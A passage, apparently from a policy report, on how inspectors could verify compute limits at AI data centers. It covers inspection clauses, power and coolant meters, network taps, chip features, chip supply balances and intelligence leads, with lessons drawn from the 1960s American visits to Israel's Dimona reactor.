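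Model theft is a more serious objection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Baker and colleagues treat protection against theft as a requirement for any international system. Inspectors who count racks and trace pipes do not need to connect anything to the host's machines, and the host could search the inspectors on the way in and out. Checking a workload requires code and data, but inspectors can run the check on separate computers that both sides have secured.

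These measures resolve most objections to counting chips and entering rooms. They are less effective for secret military work, where even the number of chips may be sensitive. Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters, and to randomly chosen chips or racks. This would reduce disputes, but smaller sites, which could hold 5,000 chips, would have to be covered by other methods.

### Model clauses

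An agreement could put these terms into five clauses. The numbers suit a site like the illustrative one and would need adjusting for others. For example, at half an hour per rack, four teams could check 245 racks in about 31 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 84 hours, which would leave more than two days for measuring halls and reading records.

1. Notice: The inspectorate informs the state 24 hours before its team lands and names the site after landing. The state brings the team to the site within six hours. As soon as the inspectors name the site, the host stops all movement of computing equipment and preserves every job record and checkpoint.
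2. Duration: The team may stay for 84 hours, work at any time of day or night, and extend its stay once by 48 hours. The inspectors set the timetable. A tour that the host offers on other terms does not count as an inspection.
3. Choice of rooms: The inspectors may enter any room on the site on two hours' notice, including rooms that the host calls empty, unfinished or leased. The host may cover screens and labels but may not stop a job or switch off equipment without the inspectors' consent.
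4. Records: The host provides original job, power, cooling and maintenance records for the whole period since the last inspection. The inspectors choose which entries to check, on computers that both sides have secured.
5. Refusal: If the host refuses or delays access, the inspectorate reports a violation of the agreement, whatever the host's reason. It counts the closed area as holding as many undeclared chips as its power supply could run until inspectors have entered. If the area is still closed after seven days, the host disconnects its power under the inspectors' supervision.

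## Using instruments that the host does not control

On April 20, 1967, the day they arrived in Israel, the American visitors asked to take smears at Dimona. A smear is a piece of cloth or paper that an inspector rubs on a surface to pick up particles for a laboratory to analyze. A few specks can show that someone has handled plutonium nearby. Two days later, at the site, the physicist Amos de-Shalit refused the request after checking with someone else. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, he said that the original agreement on the visits ruled out instruments, photographs and sampling. The team later gave its opinion that Dimona stored no highly radioactive waste, the kind that reprocessing leaves behind, but it could not test this with a sample from the waste tanks.

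Smears would have been more conclusive in some places than in others. Israel had disclosed to the 1964 team 150 grams of French plutonium for experiments, so plutonium traces in the laboratories that handled it would have had an innocent explanation, but traces in a canteen or an air-filter building would have been much harder to explain.

### Gauges, a Geiger counter and the blue glow

Edwin Kintner, who went to Dimona in 1968 and 1969, told Cohen and Miller that the rules had let his team bring a Geiger counter. He recalled climbing 50 or 60 feet down a ladder with a colleague into a tank for radioactive liquid, where they measured too little activity to indicate residue from reprocessing. His account conflicts with the refusal of 1967. The Israelis may have relaxed the rule a year later, or tolerated a counter that visitors carried for their own safety, or Kintner may have misremembered,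 as he did about other details. If the reading was real, it was good evidence about that tank, but a hidden plant would presumably have had its own tanks.

Kintner also looked at the used fuel in its storage pool. The fuel gives off particles that travel faster than light does in water, which produces a blue glow, and he judged from the color roughly how long the fuel had been in the reactor. He concluded that it held enough plutonium for one or two weapons. When Miller told him about the false control room, Kintner replied that nobody could fake that glow. He was right, and his estimate did not depend on Israeli instruments. But it covered only the fuel in the pool, not the reprocessing plant under another building.

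In 1964, the team was looking at the right object, the uranium tanks, but had no reading it could trust. According to the U.S. Inspection Team, the Israelis said that solution from the first stage of processing contained 50 to 60 grams of uranium per liter. At those concentrations, 9½ tonnes of uranium would fill between 158 and 190 cubic meters, so the stated range alone left an uncertainty of about 20 percent, not counting any error in the gauges. Measuring the liquid level with a dipstick and taking a sample of the solution would have removed most of that uncertainty.

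Data-center inspectors would need an independent instrument, meaning a measuring device that they supply or have vetted and whose readings the host cannot alter unnoticed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that the counters built into AI chips do not qualify because the host controls the chips and the software that report the figures. The paper instead considers sensors outside the chip, whose readings can reach inspectors without passing through the host's electronics.

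### Power meters

A meter at the illustrative site's substation would not expose the undeclared chips on its own, because the host could attribute the extra power to cooling. Inspectors would learn more from two sets of meters inside the building. One set would go on the main cables that feed the data halls, and the other on the power supply of each declared rack. If the undeclared racks drew on the same main cables:

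- Main cables into the halls: 82.5 megawatts
- All declared racks added together: 75 megawatts
- Unexplained: 7.5 megawatts

This comparison does not require estimating how much power a chip should use, which is the weak point of the power balance. A 1 percent meter error would be about 0.8 megawatts, so the 70 undeclared racks would be obvious. Seven undeclared racks, enough for 10²⁵ operations in 231 days, would draw slightly less than the error and could go unnoticed. Racks on a separate cable would not appear in the comparison.

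Suitable meters are sold commercially, but inspectors would have to calibrate them. A large meter reads a small copy of the current from a coil around the cable and multiplies it by a fixed ratio. If the ratio is wrong, every reading is wrong by the same proportion. Inspectors could check the ratio by clamping their own coil beside the first one and comparing the readings, or by connecting heaters of known power and confirming that the reading rises by the right amount.

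Faster sensors might also help show what a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200, a chip for AI data centers, while it trained models, answered queries or did unrelated work. In some recordings, the researchers hid periods of training inside a job declared as answering queries, which is a small-scale decoy workload. The recordings apparently contain 10 million readings a second. At two bytes per reading, 50,000 such sensors would produce a terabyte every second, so inspectors would have to analyze the readings on the spot or switch the sensors on at random moments.

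*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) takes the cheaper approach of using a single meter for the whole facility, read 20 times a second. Its mathematical model assumes that everything between the chips and the meter, including any energy storage, passes changes in power through unmodified. Large batteries would smooth out those changes, so inspectors would want the meter between the batteries and the chips. Power use alone does not reveal the type of job. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* examines only whether it can reveal how much computation took place, and describes even that as an open question. For now, power meters seem safer to rely on for finding undeclared racks than for identifying workloads.

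### Heat and coolant sensors

A clamp-on flow meter sends ultrasound through the wall of a pipe, so inspectors can fit one without cutting into the pipe. Combined with thermometers on the supply and return pipes, it measures the heat that the coolant carries away. These instruments are also ordinary industrial products, though less precise than electricity meters. If the flow reading were off by 2 percent and the 10-degree temperature difference by 0.2 degrees (also 2 percent), the result for the illustrative site would be off by about 3.3 megawatts in the worst case. That error would be too small to hide the undeclared chips' 7.5 megawatts.

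Heat sensors can fail in much the same way as the tank gauges at Dimona. Many cooling systems use water mixed with glycol, which carries a few percent less heat per liter than pure water. Inspectors who were not allowed to sample the coolant would have to trust the host about the mixture. Coolant measurements would also miss any heat that left in the air.

Heat sensors are mainly useful as a check on the electricity meters, since a host that falsified one set of readings would have to falsify the other to match. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, credits this kind of cross-checking with making the IAEA's system work. The agency compares states' reports with its own findings and outside information. Krawec also describes an AI version of the inventory that nuclear sites file, which would list network hardware and cooling systems along with chips.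 Inspectors could use this list to decide where to place their sensors. Krawec considers such an inventory hard to introduce at present because no international body could require it.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Stock exchanges already use such equipment. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a draft design for monitoring between rival states, Naci Cankaya notes that Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices to capture and time-stamp traffic at its Frankfurt exchange.

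Baker and colleagues describe two main places for a tap. A tap between individual chips could record nearly everything the chips exchange, but engineers would have to modify some of the most advanced and proprietary hardware in the building. The hardware between servers or racks is easier to modify, and less data flows there, closer to 100 gigabytes a second. That would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the taps would have to keep random samples or process the data immediately. If the host encrypts the traffic, inspectors also need a way to use the key without taking it away.

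Taps on the declared racks would record nothing from undeclared racks that exchanged data only with each other. But the 5,000 undeclared chips would need training data, and the host would eventually want the finished model. If either passed through the site's main connection, a tap there would record traffic that did not match any declared job. Either could also be carried on storage drives, so guards would have to look for drives at the gate.

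Taps would be more useful for finding hidden work on declared chips. Cankaya proposes enclosing groups of a few hundred chips so that data can enter and leave only through tapped cables. Inspectors would then re-run samples of the declared work and check that it accounts for the data that came out. This method suits chips that answer users' questions, but a large training run would need a much bigger enclosure or taps on far faster cables. Engineers have not yet shown that the simplest kind of tap works reliably at those speeds.

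Data might also leave the enclosure as radio signals or as small variations on a power line. Cankaya thinks inspectors could realistically keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second but could not eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to get out, but the same leak could carry 125 characters of text every second. The limit would therefore protect much better against someone removing a secretly trained model than against someone secretly using one.

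### Cameras and seals

Cameras and seals record movement. A seal is a tag, wire or coating that shows whether someone has opened a door or cabinet. Scher and Thiergart would monitor the counted chips with cameras that are already available.

Cameras at the gates could record the delivery of the 70 racks of undeclared chips, but only if they were installed before the racks arrived. Racks that were already behind a false wall might never pass a camera. Even then, technicians would have to replace failed chips, so a camera in the corridor could show them carrying parts into a room that the host had listed as storage.

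The hosts at Dimona refused photographs as well as samples. In 1964 the prime minister's scientific adviser, Ephraim Katchalski, told the visitors that pictures might somehow reach the Egyptians. The IAEA deals with similar fears by reviewing recordings at the site, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centers.

Seals also protect the other instruments, since a host that could open a power meter unnoticed could change its readings. However, Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make a seal that reliably resists tampering by a highly capable state, and therefore proposes also monitoring the sealed equipment with cameras, sensors or guards.

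### Features built into the chips

A chip could in principle log its own jobs. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved basic software, could ensure that it always does. The chip would sign each log with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, to prove where the log came from. Because the log would come from inside the chip, Baker and colleagues think it could eventually leave less room for error than any outside measurement.

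A chip could also help inspectors confirm where it is. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers in known places send a chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a millisecond proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometers from the server. This might show that a chip had left the country, but it could not distinguish a chip in a declared hall from one in a hidden room next door. A host that extracted the chip's signing key could also have another device answer in its place.

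A stronger version would make chips slow down or stop unless they regularly received permission to continue. It is the only instrument discussed here that could affect the 5,000 undeclared chips without anyone having to find them. It would also give a rival a way to switch off a country's data centers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

Current chips are probably not secure enough for any of this. Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with some of these features, but Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high official certification. Manufacturers often cannot fix such flaws after making the chip. Replacing the 50,000 declared chips would cost $1.5 billion at $30,000 each,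 the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100.

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in adding a secure processor beside each existing chip. It could save copies of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with, and its case might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

### How two rivals could trust the same device

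Inspectors need to know that the host has not altered a device, and the host needs to know that the device is not being used to spy on it. Baker and colleagues would start with a simple, published design that both sides examine or develop together. The host could watch the devices being made, scan them and take a random sample apart. Inspectors would use suppliers they trust, put the devices in tamper-evident cases and regularly examine a random sample of the cases.

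Random dismantling helps the inspectors more than the host. Suppose the illustrative site has 700 identical devices, one per declared rack, and the two sides take 30 of them apart:

- If the host altered 70 devices to hide a tenth of the declared chips' work, the chance of finding at least one is about 96 percent.
- If the inspectors' government put a spying device in just one, the chance of finding it is about 4 percent.

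The host must therefore also control what the devices can send out. It could keep them off the internet and let inspectors read them only under supervision. Inspectors would analyze secret code and data only on computers that both sides have secured. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors supply and run these computers, while the host controls the room, blocks other signals and searches people as they leave.

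Cankaya thinks rivals should give up on finding a complex chip that both can trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding a part or altering the layout. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft design therefore has each side rely on its own electronics, and the only shared parts are simple optical ones. A fiber splitter, for example, can consist of two glass strands fused together so that light from one cable continues into two, and inspectors can check it with a microscope. The system would work as follows:

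1. A tap computes digital fingerprints of the passing data and sends out only the fingerprints. The host keeps the data.
2. A splitter gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends. The host computes the same fingerprints and confirms that nothing else has left.
3. The host passes the fingerprints on through its own equipment, to remove any message hidden in the timing or the light. Another splitter lets the inspectors' device confirm that the host has not changed them.
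4. Later, the inspectors choose fingerprints at random. The host brings the matching data into a sealed room on the site, where computers belonging to the host, the inspectors and a third party each check it.
5. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree.

The last step gives every party a veto, which a host could use by having its computer disagree repeatedly. Cankaya would investigate each disagreement but doesn't specify how. An inspection agreement should probably treat repeated unexplained disagreements as a refusal of access. Inspectors could also abuse this step by having their device fault deliberately, since each fault could pass them one bit of secret information. The two sides would therefore also have to limit the number of faults.

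No one has tested a complete system of this kind. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people largely agreed on a similar basic approach, but it says technical demonstrations are still at a very early stage. Participants also found that China had essentially no research community working on AI treaty verification, which is a serious gap in a plan that depends on joint design.

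### A day's measurements or a year's

Inspectors could carry some of these instruments in for a visit and leave others running between visits.

| Instrument | Carried in for a visit | Left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Check the installed meters and measure that day's load | Show changes before and after each visit |
| Heat and flow sensors | Test whether that day's heat matches the electricity | Show unmetered loads that run only between visits |
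| Network taps | Little use, because fitting them interrupts work | Provide evidence of every job since the last visit |
| Cameras and seals | Provide pictures to compare with the next visit | Show when racks move or cabinets open |
| Chip features | Allow inspectors to read logs, if the chips keep them | Build up those logs |

A host can prepare a decoy workload for a one-day measurement, so continuous recording is much more useful for checking what chips do. But an instrument left behind spends months in the host's building, where the host could tamper with it. The best arrangement is for inspectors to leave recorders in place and test them at each visit with meters they bring themselves.

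Continuous power records are easy to store. One eight-byte reading per second from each of 700 racks adds up to about 177 gigabytes a year, which fits on a small memory card, whereas a single network tap could collect that much in two seconds.

Recorders will sometimes fail, but a gap does not have to ruin the evidence. If every recorder at the site stopped for a day, the inspectors would lose track of 1.2 million chip-hours, about 4 percent of what a run of 10²⁶ operations requires. The inspectors could add up such gaps and investigate when the total became large enough to matter. For a limit of 10²⁵ operations, gaps totaling a little over two days in a year would be too much.

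In one test that could fit into a single visit, inspectors fill the memory of a group of chips with random data and then request pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If a chip returns the right data quickly, its memory has no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that the test would take tens of minutes for fast memory and hours for storage drives. It would interrupt the host's work and would not show what the chips were doing the previous day. Researchers also have not yet shown that response times can distinguish a chip's own memory from a neighboring server's.

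### Spying, cost and delay

The 1967 team discussed the fear of espionage with its hosts. Israel did not want IAEA inspections, so the team asked whether it might accept them if all plans and detailed data stayed in the inspected country. De-Shalit seemed interested. He said other countries, particularly Germany, worried that disclosing technical details would help their commercial competitors. He also wanted a way to settle disputes that protected commercial and security secrets. The team never got an official answer. Keeping data on site and releasing only fingerprints or a verdict is a modern form of the same idea.

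Sensors that take millions of readings a second may reveal details of a company's software, since attackers use similar measurements to steal secrets from chips. A meter that takes one reading a second reveals far less and is enough to find undeclared racks. Inspectors should use the slowest sensor that gives them the information they need, which would also make it harder for a host to justify a refusal.

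Cankaya's target is for the instruments to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1 percent. If the illustrative site's declared chips cost $1.5 billion, 1 percent is $15 million, or about $21,000 per rack. That should easily pay for power meters, flow sensors and cameras. Whether it would also pay for network taps depends on how much traffic they have to handle, which Cankaya lists as an open question. Precise checks might need a sensor for every AI chip, and Baker and colleagues note that this would mean making and installing millions of sensors worldwide.

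A commenter on Cankaya's draft raised an indirect drawback, arguing that requiring every program to give exactly repeatable results, so that inspectors could re-run it, would slow both honest and forbidden work and drive both to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that common software for answering users' questions already gives repeatable results. The commenter accepted this but still expected problems with training.

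Cankaya wants a system that engineers can install in weeks or months, and the simpler instruments could probably meet that goal. If fitting a meter and a seal took two hours per rack, ten crews around the clock could equip all 700 racks in about six days. An agreement could therefore start with power meters, heat sensors and cameras, and add network taps once independent teams had tried to defeat them. Even the complete system would cover only data centers that inspectors know about. Cankaya leaves undeclared sites out of the design and thinks finding them is more a political problem than a technical one.

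## Using intelligence and chip supply records

Instruments inside a data center cannot detect a second one that the host has kept secret. To find it, inspectors need evidence from outside the site, which can also help them decide where to look inside. American officials had such evidence about Dimona before any of their scientists went there.

### The report of December 1960

On December 2, 1960, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which spoke for several American agencies, reported that Israel was building a large reactor and a plutonium separation plant near Beersheba. The committee did not explain how it knew. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes this as the only known American intelligence report to state the finding correctly and without hedging.

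American estimates began to hedge within a week. A CIA estimate of December 8 called plutonium for weapons "at least one major purpose" of the site but also listed research and electricity as possible purposes. The Atomic Energy Commission's director of intelligence circulated much the same list (Reichardt, 1960). According to Cohen and Burr, every American estimate from 1961 until at least 1967 assumed that Israel had not yet decided whether to build the separation plant. An October 1964 estimate called the lack of such a plant a "major deficiency" in any weapons program.

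Nobody has found out why the committee's conclusion disappeared. Cohen and Burr suggest that only a few people may have known of it. It may also have disappeared because it came without an explanation. Later analysts cannot test a conclusion if they don't know the basis for it, and they can easily drop it once the host offers a reasonable story. An inspectorate should therefore record in its files the evidence behind each judgment, or at least the name of someone who has seen it.

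### What Washington told the visitors

Culler told Hersh that he never received the CIA's early photographic evidence of digging. According to the National Security Archive's *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection* (2013), John Hadden, the CIA's station chief in Israel, had instructions not to have any contact with the teams, let alone brief them.

Edwin Kintner remembered the preparation differently. He told Cohen and Miller that he had spent several days at the CIA before his trips and had seen satellite photographs sharp enough to count the roof tiles. Both accounts could be true. By 1968 a building had covered the excavation for years, and even a perfect new photograph would have shown just the roof, so only the pictures from 1960 could have helped.

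The 1965 team did receive some leads. At a State Department briefing two weeks before the visit, officials mentioned reports that Israel had "secretly expanded" the site since the previous visit, had bought uranium from Argentina, and had seen its French technicians leave. Cohen and Burr write that American intelligence treated all three reports as fact. The third was at best partly right, because the team found about 40 foreigners still at Dimona, about 18 of them at the reactor, according to the report that Brown sent to Congress. A visit can correct intelligence, as well as the reverse, if the visitors know what they are supposed to check.

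### Uranium from Argentina

Israel's purchase of Argentine uranium was the best lead from outside the Dimona visits in the 1960s, and it shows how slowly friendly governments can share such a lead. Late in 1963 Argentina secretly agreed to sell Israel at least 80 tons of yellowcake, a concentrate made from uranium ore. Canadian intelligence discovered the deal the following spring and told the British. The Canadians hesitated to tell the Americans because Washington had refused to share the results of its latest visit to Dimona.

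When the news did reach Washington, officials doubted it because they had no information of their own and Argentina had not reported the exports in its official bulletin. Their doubts led the Canadians to re-examine their own sources and begin to distrust them too. The US embassy in Buenos Aires settled the question in September 1964 by reporting that Argentina had authorized the sale of 100 tons. American intelligence concluded that this was far more than Dimona needed for research.

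Yellowcake is about 85 percent uranium by weight, and the reactor held 8.35 tonnes of uranium:

- 80 to 100 tons of yellowcake × 0.85 ≈ 68 to 85 tons of uranium
- 68 to 85 tons ÷ 8.35 tonnes per load ≈ 8 to 10 full loads of the reactor

American visitors then had to ask the Israelis about the foreign uranium. In January 1965 the Israelis said such questions were "outside the scope of this visit" and suggested using normal diplomatic channels. The American ambassador decided to wait for instructions from Washington. In 1966 Dimona's new director, Joseph Tulipman, acted as though he had never heard of the material, according to the Atomic Energy Commission. An Israeli diplomat later explained that such information was for "higher officials" only. In June 1966 the ambassador asked the foreign minister, Abba Eban, who promised to inquire. The National Security Archive notes that no answer has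 ever surfaced.

The scientists could not ask because the question was a diplomatic matter, and the diplomats did not ask at a high level for over a year. Meanwhile, the 1966 team's accounts of the site's own uranium balanced almost perfectly, at about 41 tonnes. The uranium missing from the national account was 1.7 to 2.1 times the total the team had counted.

A senior French official told the British in 1964 that France kept "meticulous" records of the fuel it supplied and expected back. But its agreement with Israel was loosely drafted and did not forbid Israel from using uranium from other countries in the Dimona reactor. An AI agreement should cover chips from every supplier and oblige the host to answer questions about chips that are not at the site under inspection.

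### The sources of 1967

In February 1967 several Israelis told the US embassy that Dimona had a finished or nearly finished separation plant, that the reactor had been running at full capacity, and that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. On March 9 Hughes (1967), the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote in *Nuclear Developments* that he could "neither prove nor disprove" the claims. No physical evidence or first-hand observation supported them, but they were plausible.

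Hughes's memo is a good example of how to weigh a human source. Some of his information came from a group of professors who had campaigned against an Israeli bomb since 1961. He considered them biased and remote from the government's inner circle, but he noticed that they might have colleagues or relatives working at Dimona and recommended cultivating them for more specific information. He also saw that the 1966 team's findings were out of date, because Israel had since had time, in theory, to install a small plant inside existing buildings. He wrote that only another inspection could settle whether it had, and he wanted one without delay.

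He was less accurate on the details. Another source had put the plant's capacity at 250 kilograms of fuel a day, and Hughes replied that Israel could not have concealed so large a plant within the complex as it stood in April 1966. That was reasonable considering only the buildings that visitors had seen. He also doubted the estimate of six to eight weeks because his bureau expected designing a warhead to take about two years, but Israel assembled its first devices about three months after the sources spoke.

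Ambassador Walworth Barbour was more cautious. On the same day as the memo, he wrote that he was pleased with a skeptical assessment by the department's Near East bureau. His own impression was that Dimona was "not running at full blast," according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

The April team, which reported that there was no separation plant, may have had a lead. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, its members asked their hosts whether the French company Saint-Gobain was designing a reprocessing plant for Israel, and the hosts said no. Saint-Gobain had supplied the plant beneath the site. The team may have guessed, since the company was known for similar work in France. Either way, the visitors had the right name but could ask only the people with the most reason to deny it. Others would have had to question Saint-Gobain's subcontractors or check what passed through the ports.

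### The ship to France

Outside evidence can also support a false story. Kintner recalled that the CIA confirmed a shipment of used fuel to France, but Cohen and Burr say none ever went back. If both are right, the agency may have confirmed only what it could see, a ship and a cargo, which the team then took as confirmation of what was in the containers.

Inspectors of data centers could make the same mistake with a customs record. Suppose a host says it has exported 5,000 old chips, and the record shows that a container left on the stated day. The container could hold all of the chips, half of them, or only empty server cases. Before they accept outside evidence, inspectors should ask whether it would look different if the host's story were false. The customs record would look the same, but a list of serial numbers that the buyer had read from the chips on arrival would probably look different.

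### Following a data center from outside

Outside observation works best while a site is being built. In 1960 Israeli officials claimed Dimona was a textile plant, a cover story that Cohen and Burr (2015) traced with the help of a retired Treasury official. But photographs from that year, probably taken by British and American military attachés, plainly show a reactor dome.

Large data centers are about as conspicuous. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of them, which it compiles from satellite images and building permits. It estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outdoors. This method works for a site as large as the illustrative one, which draws 99 megawatts. A separate hidden site with only the 5,000 undeclared chips would draw about 9 megawatts, and from above it could pass for a factory or a refrigerated warehouse.

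| Evidence | What it could reveal about 5,000 hidden chips | Main weakness | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Construction, outdoor coolers, a warm roof | Many ordinary buildings give off as much heat | Anyone can buy images, and researchers use them to follow large sites |
| Grid connections | A new 9-megawatt supply | The site may generate its own power | Utilities hold the records, and no international inspectorate has a right to them |
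| Construction and equipment orders | Transformers, chillers and racks sent to an unexpected address | Other industries buy much of the same equipment | Suppliers hold the records |
| Staff and whistleblowers | What the building is for and which jobs it runs | The host may rely on a few loyal people | No AI agreement exists for staff to report under |
| Chip sales and locations | Chips that left the factory and appear in no declaration | Resale and smuggling | Makers know their buyers, but there is no international register |

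Each kind of record is more useful when combined with the others. A 9-megawatt grid connection is unremarkable on its own, but a hidden training run would draw nearly the same power day and night for 231 days, whereas most factories slow down on weekends and holidays. If a building with this pattern of power use was said to be for furniture storage, and its owner had ordered liquid-cooling equipment, inspectors would have good reason to ask for a visit.

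Baker and colleagues class satellite images, public information and suppliers' records as supplements because a careful host could evade each of them. But they point out that evading one kind of evidence often creates another. A host might put a data center underwater to hide it from satellites, but few companies have ever built one, and their employees would know about the order. A host could choose an ordinary underground site instead, but that would cost more and require more accomplices than building in the open.

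These methods work poorly when a host spreads training over many small sites. Ten buildings with 500 chips each would draw less than a megawatt apiece, and satellite analysts would not notice them. Baker and colleagues have more confidence in whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip for detecting this kind of training.

### People who know

Training a leading model has taken many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and the lists probably leave out the staff who build and maintain the data centers. Any of these people might notice a violation, though a host would presumably involve as few of them as possible in one.

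Baker and colleagues propose formal programs in which employees could confidentially read some of what their employer has declared and say whether it is true. This would help because a technician who looks after 770 racks may not know that the host declared only 700. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would make it harder for the host to suppress reports, and anonymity and rewards would encourage employees to make them. If inspectors met every employee in turn, the host couldn't tell who had reported something.

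The Dimona record is mixed on whether insiders will reveal a hidden facility. By 1967 the site employed about 1,200 people, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the underground plant. The secret had apparently begun to leak by February of that year, but Washington did not know how far to believe the people who came forward. Nearly twenty years passed before a later employee, Mordechai Vanunu, told the press about the plant. Israeli agents abducted him and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, so any program that invites people to speak has to plan for their safety.

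AI may also weaken this kind of evidence, because a violation needs fewer human accomplices as models take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect that some people will still be involved, including managers and maintenance crews.

### A national chip balance

Sales records offer a way to look for hidden chips without knowing where they are. Inspectors would compare the chips that a country has acquired with those it can account for, much as the Americans might have done with all of Israel's uranium. Suppose the figures for one country are:

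- Acquired: 560,000 chips
- Retired: 40,000
- Declared and in use: 500,000
- Unexplained: 560,000 − 40,000 − 500,000 = 20,000

Twenty thousand missing chips would be enough for four hidden sites of 5,000 chips each. But if the figure of 560,000 chips acquired could be wrong by 5 percent, or 28,000 chips, the true number of unexplained chips could be anything from zero to 48,000. To detect 5,000 hidden chips this way, inspectors would need to keep the error in the number acquired below 0.9 percent (5,000 ÷ 560,000), even if the other two figures were exact.

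Outsiders' estimates are much rougher than that. Baker and colleagues cite a forecast that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024, about 14 percent either side of the midpoint. Nvidia knows how many it shipped, so a useful balance would have to start from the manufacturers' own records, which an agreement would need to make available.

Even with exact sales figures, an honest country could show a gap. If it bought 200,000 chips a year and each took ten weeks to get from the factory into a working rack, about 38,000 would be in transit or storage at any moment. Universities and small companies might own thousands more in groups too small to declare. Retired chips could instead hide a real violation. If an eighth of the 40,000 were still running, the host would have its 5,000 hidden chips and the balance would show no gap. Inspectors should ask to see retired chips destroyed,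 or at least to record which chips were retired.

Serial numbers would greatly improve the balance. From totals alone, inspectors learn only that about 20,000 chips are missing. If they had a list of every chip sold, they could cross off the declared and retired ones and see which are left, who bought them and when. If 4,000 of the missing chips went to one buyer in the same month, inspectors could start with that buyer. For new chips, the manufacturer could start such a list at the factory, and inspectors could check each change of owner. Baker and colleagues expect chips already sold to be a challenge, though they think inspectors might still be able to trace many of them.

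### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled chips are counted in the wrong country. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that hid what the goods were and where they were going. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, slightly more than the number undeclared at the illustrative site. The total number of smuggled chips is probably much larger. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. That range is too wide to support a balance accurate to 1 percent.

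A smuggled chip shows up, if at all, as missing from the country where the maker sold it. It does not appear as a surplus where it arrives, because that country's sales figures never included it. National balances therefore have to cover the countries that chips pass through, including those with no large AI industry and little interest in an AI agreement.

Renting causes a different problem, because Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips in foreign data centers without importing any. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that provide Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule is an export control and gives international inspectors no new rights, but it reflects the fact that a chip's location does not show who is using it. Even an accurate balance of the chips on a country's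 territory could miss a training run by its companies abroad. Inspectors would also need to record the main users of each cluster, and the license applications might eventually help with this if Washington agreed to share them.

### Briefing inspectors without exposing sources

Intelligence agencies have a real reason to keep inspectors in the dark. If a team walks straight to one storeroom and asks about its floor, the host will wonder who told them, and an informant may go to prison. But the inspectors cannot use what they do not know. The following arrangement, which is an inference from the Dimona record and has not been tried at a data center, would reduce the risk:

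1. The agency passes on a task and leaves out how it learned of the problem. "Find out what is under this building" is enough for an inspector, and does not reveal whether the lead came from a photograph, an intercepted call or an employee.
2. It adds how reliable the lead is and what the inspectors should expect to see if it is true. A team that expects a large pipe through the floor can recognize one.
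3. Someone looks for public evidence of the same thing, such as a commercial satellite image from the year of construction. The inspectors can then show the host the image.
4. The team puts the suspect room on a list with others. If it visits ten rooms and chose nine by lot, the host has one chance in ten of guessing which one prompted the lead.
5. Inspectors ask sensitive questions at every site. A host learns nothing from a question about Saint-Gobain, or its modern equivalent, if every host has to answer it.
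6. After the visit, a person who has seen both the intelligence and the inspectors' notes compares them. Hughes recommended a joint assessment of this kind once the 1967 team had reported.

The fourth step is limited because the host will notice if the same room is on the list at every visit. Inspectors should therefore inspect that room as thoroughly as they can the first time.

### Letting leads choose the rooms

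A lead is most valuable when there are more rooms than time. Suppose that a site has 40 rooms with enough space and power for the undeclared racks, that one of them holds the racks, and that the inspectors can search eight. If they choose at random, they have a 20 percent chance of finding the racks. Now suppose a source narrows the search to four rooms and is right half the time. The inspectors search those four and choose four of the other 36 at random:

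- If the source is right, they find the racks.
- If the source is wrong, their chance is 4 ÷ 36 ≈ 11 percent.
- Overall: 0.5 × 100 percent + 0.5 × 11 percent ≈ 56 percent

A source that is wrong half the time would therefore nearly triple the inspectors' chance of success. Half of the search is random in case the host planted the lead to draw them away. They would still have an 11 percent chance in that case, but none if they searched only the suspect rooms.

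At Dimona, a report of deep excavation could have given the inspection teams a reason to look closely at the ordinary-looking building that masked the separation plant. The National Security Archive identifies this building as a "laundry," which does not fit neatly with Hersh's description of a building with a canteen and air filters, so its identity remains uncertain. If it was the laundry, the 1964 team never went in and the 1965 team looked through it quickly. Neither team had any other reason to spend an hour of a short visit there.

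Inspectors should also use leads to decide what to do in a room. If satellite images show that a hall's coolers started running in March, they can ask for that hall's power and job records from March onward. If the chip balance shows that a missing batch was all one model, they can look for that model's racks and spare parts.

### Evidence that only one side has seen

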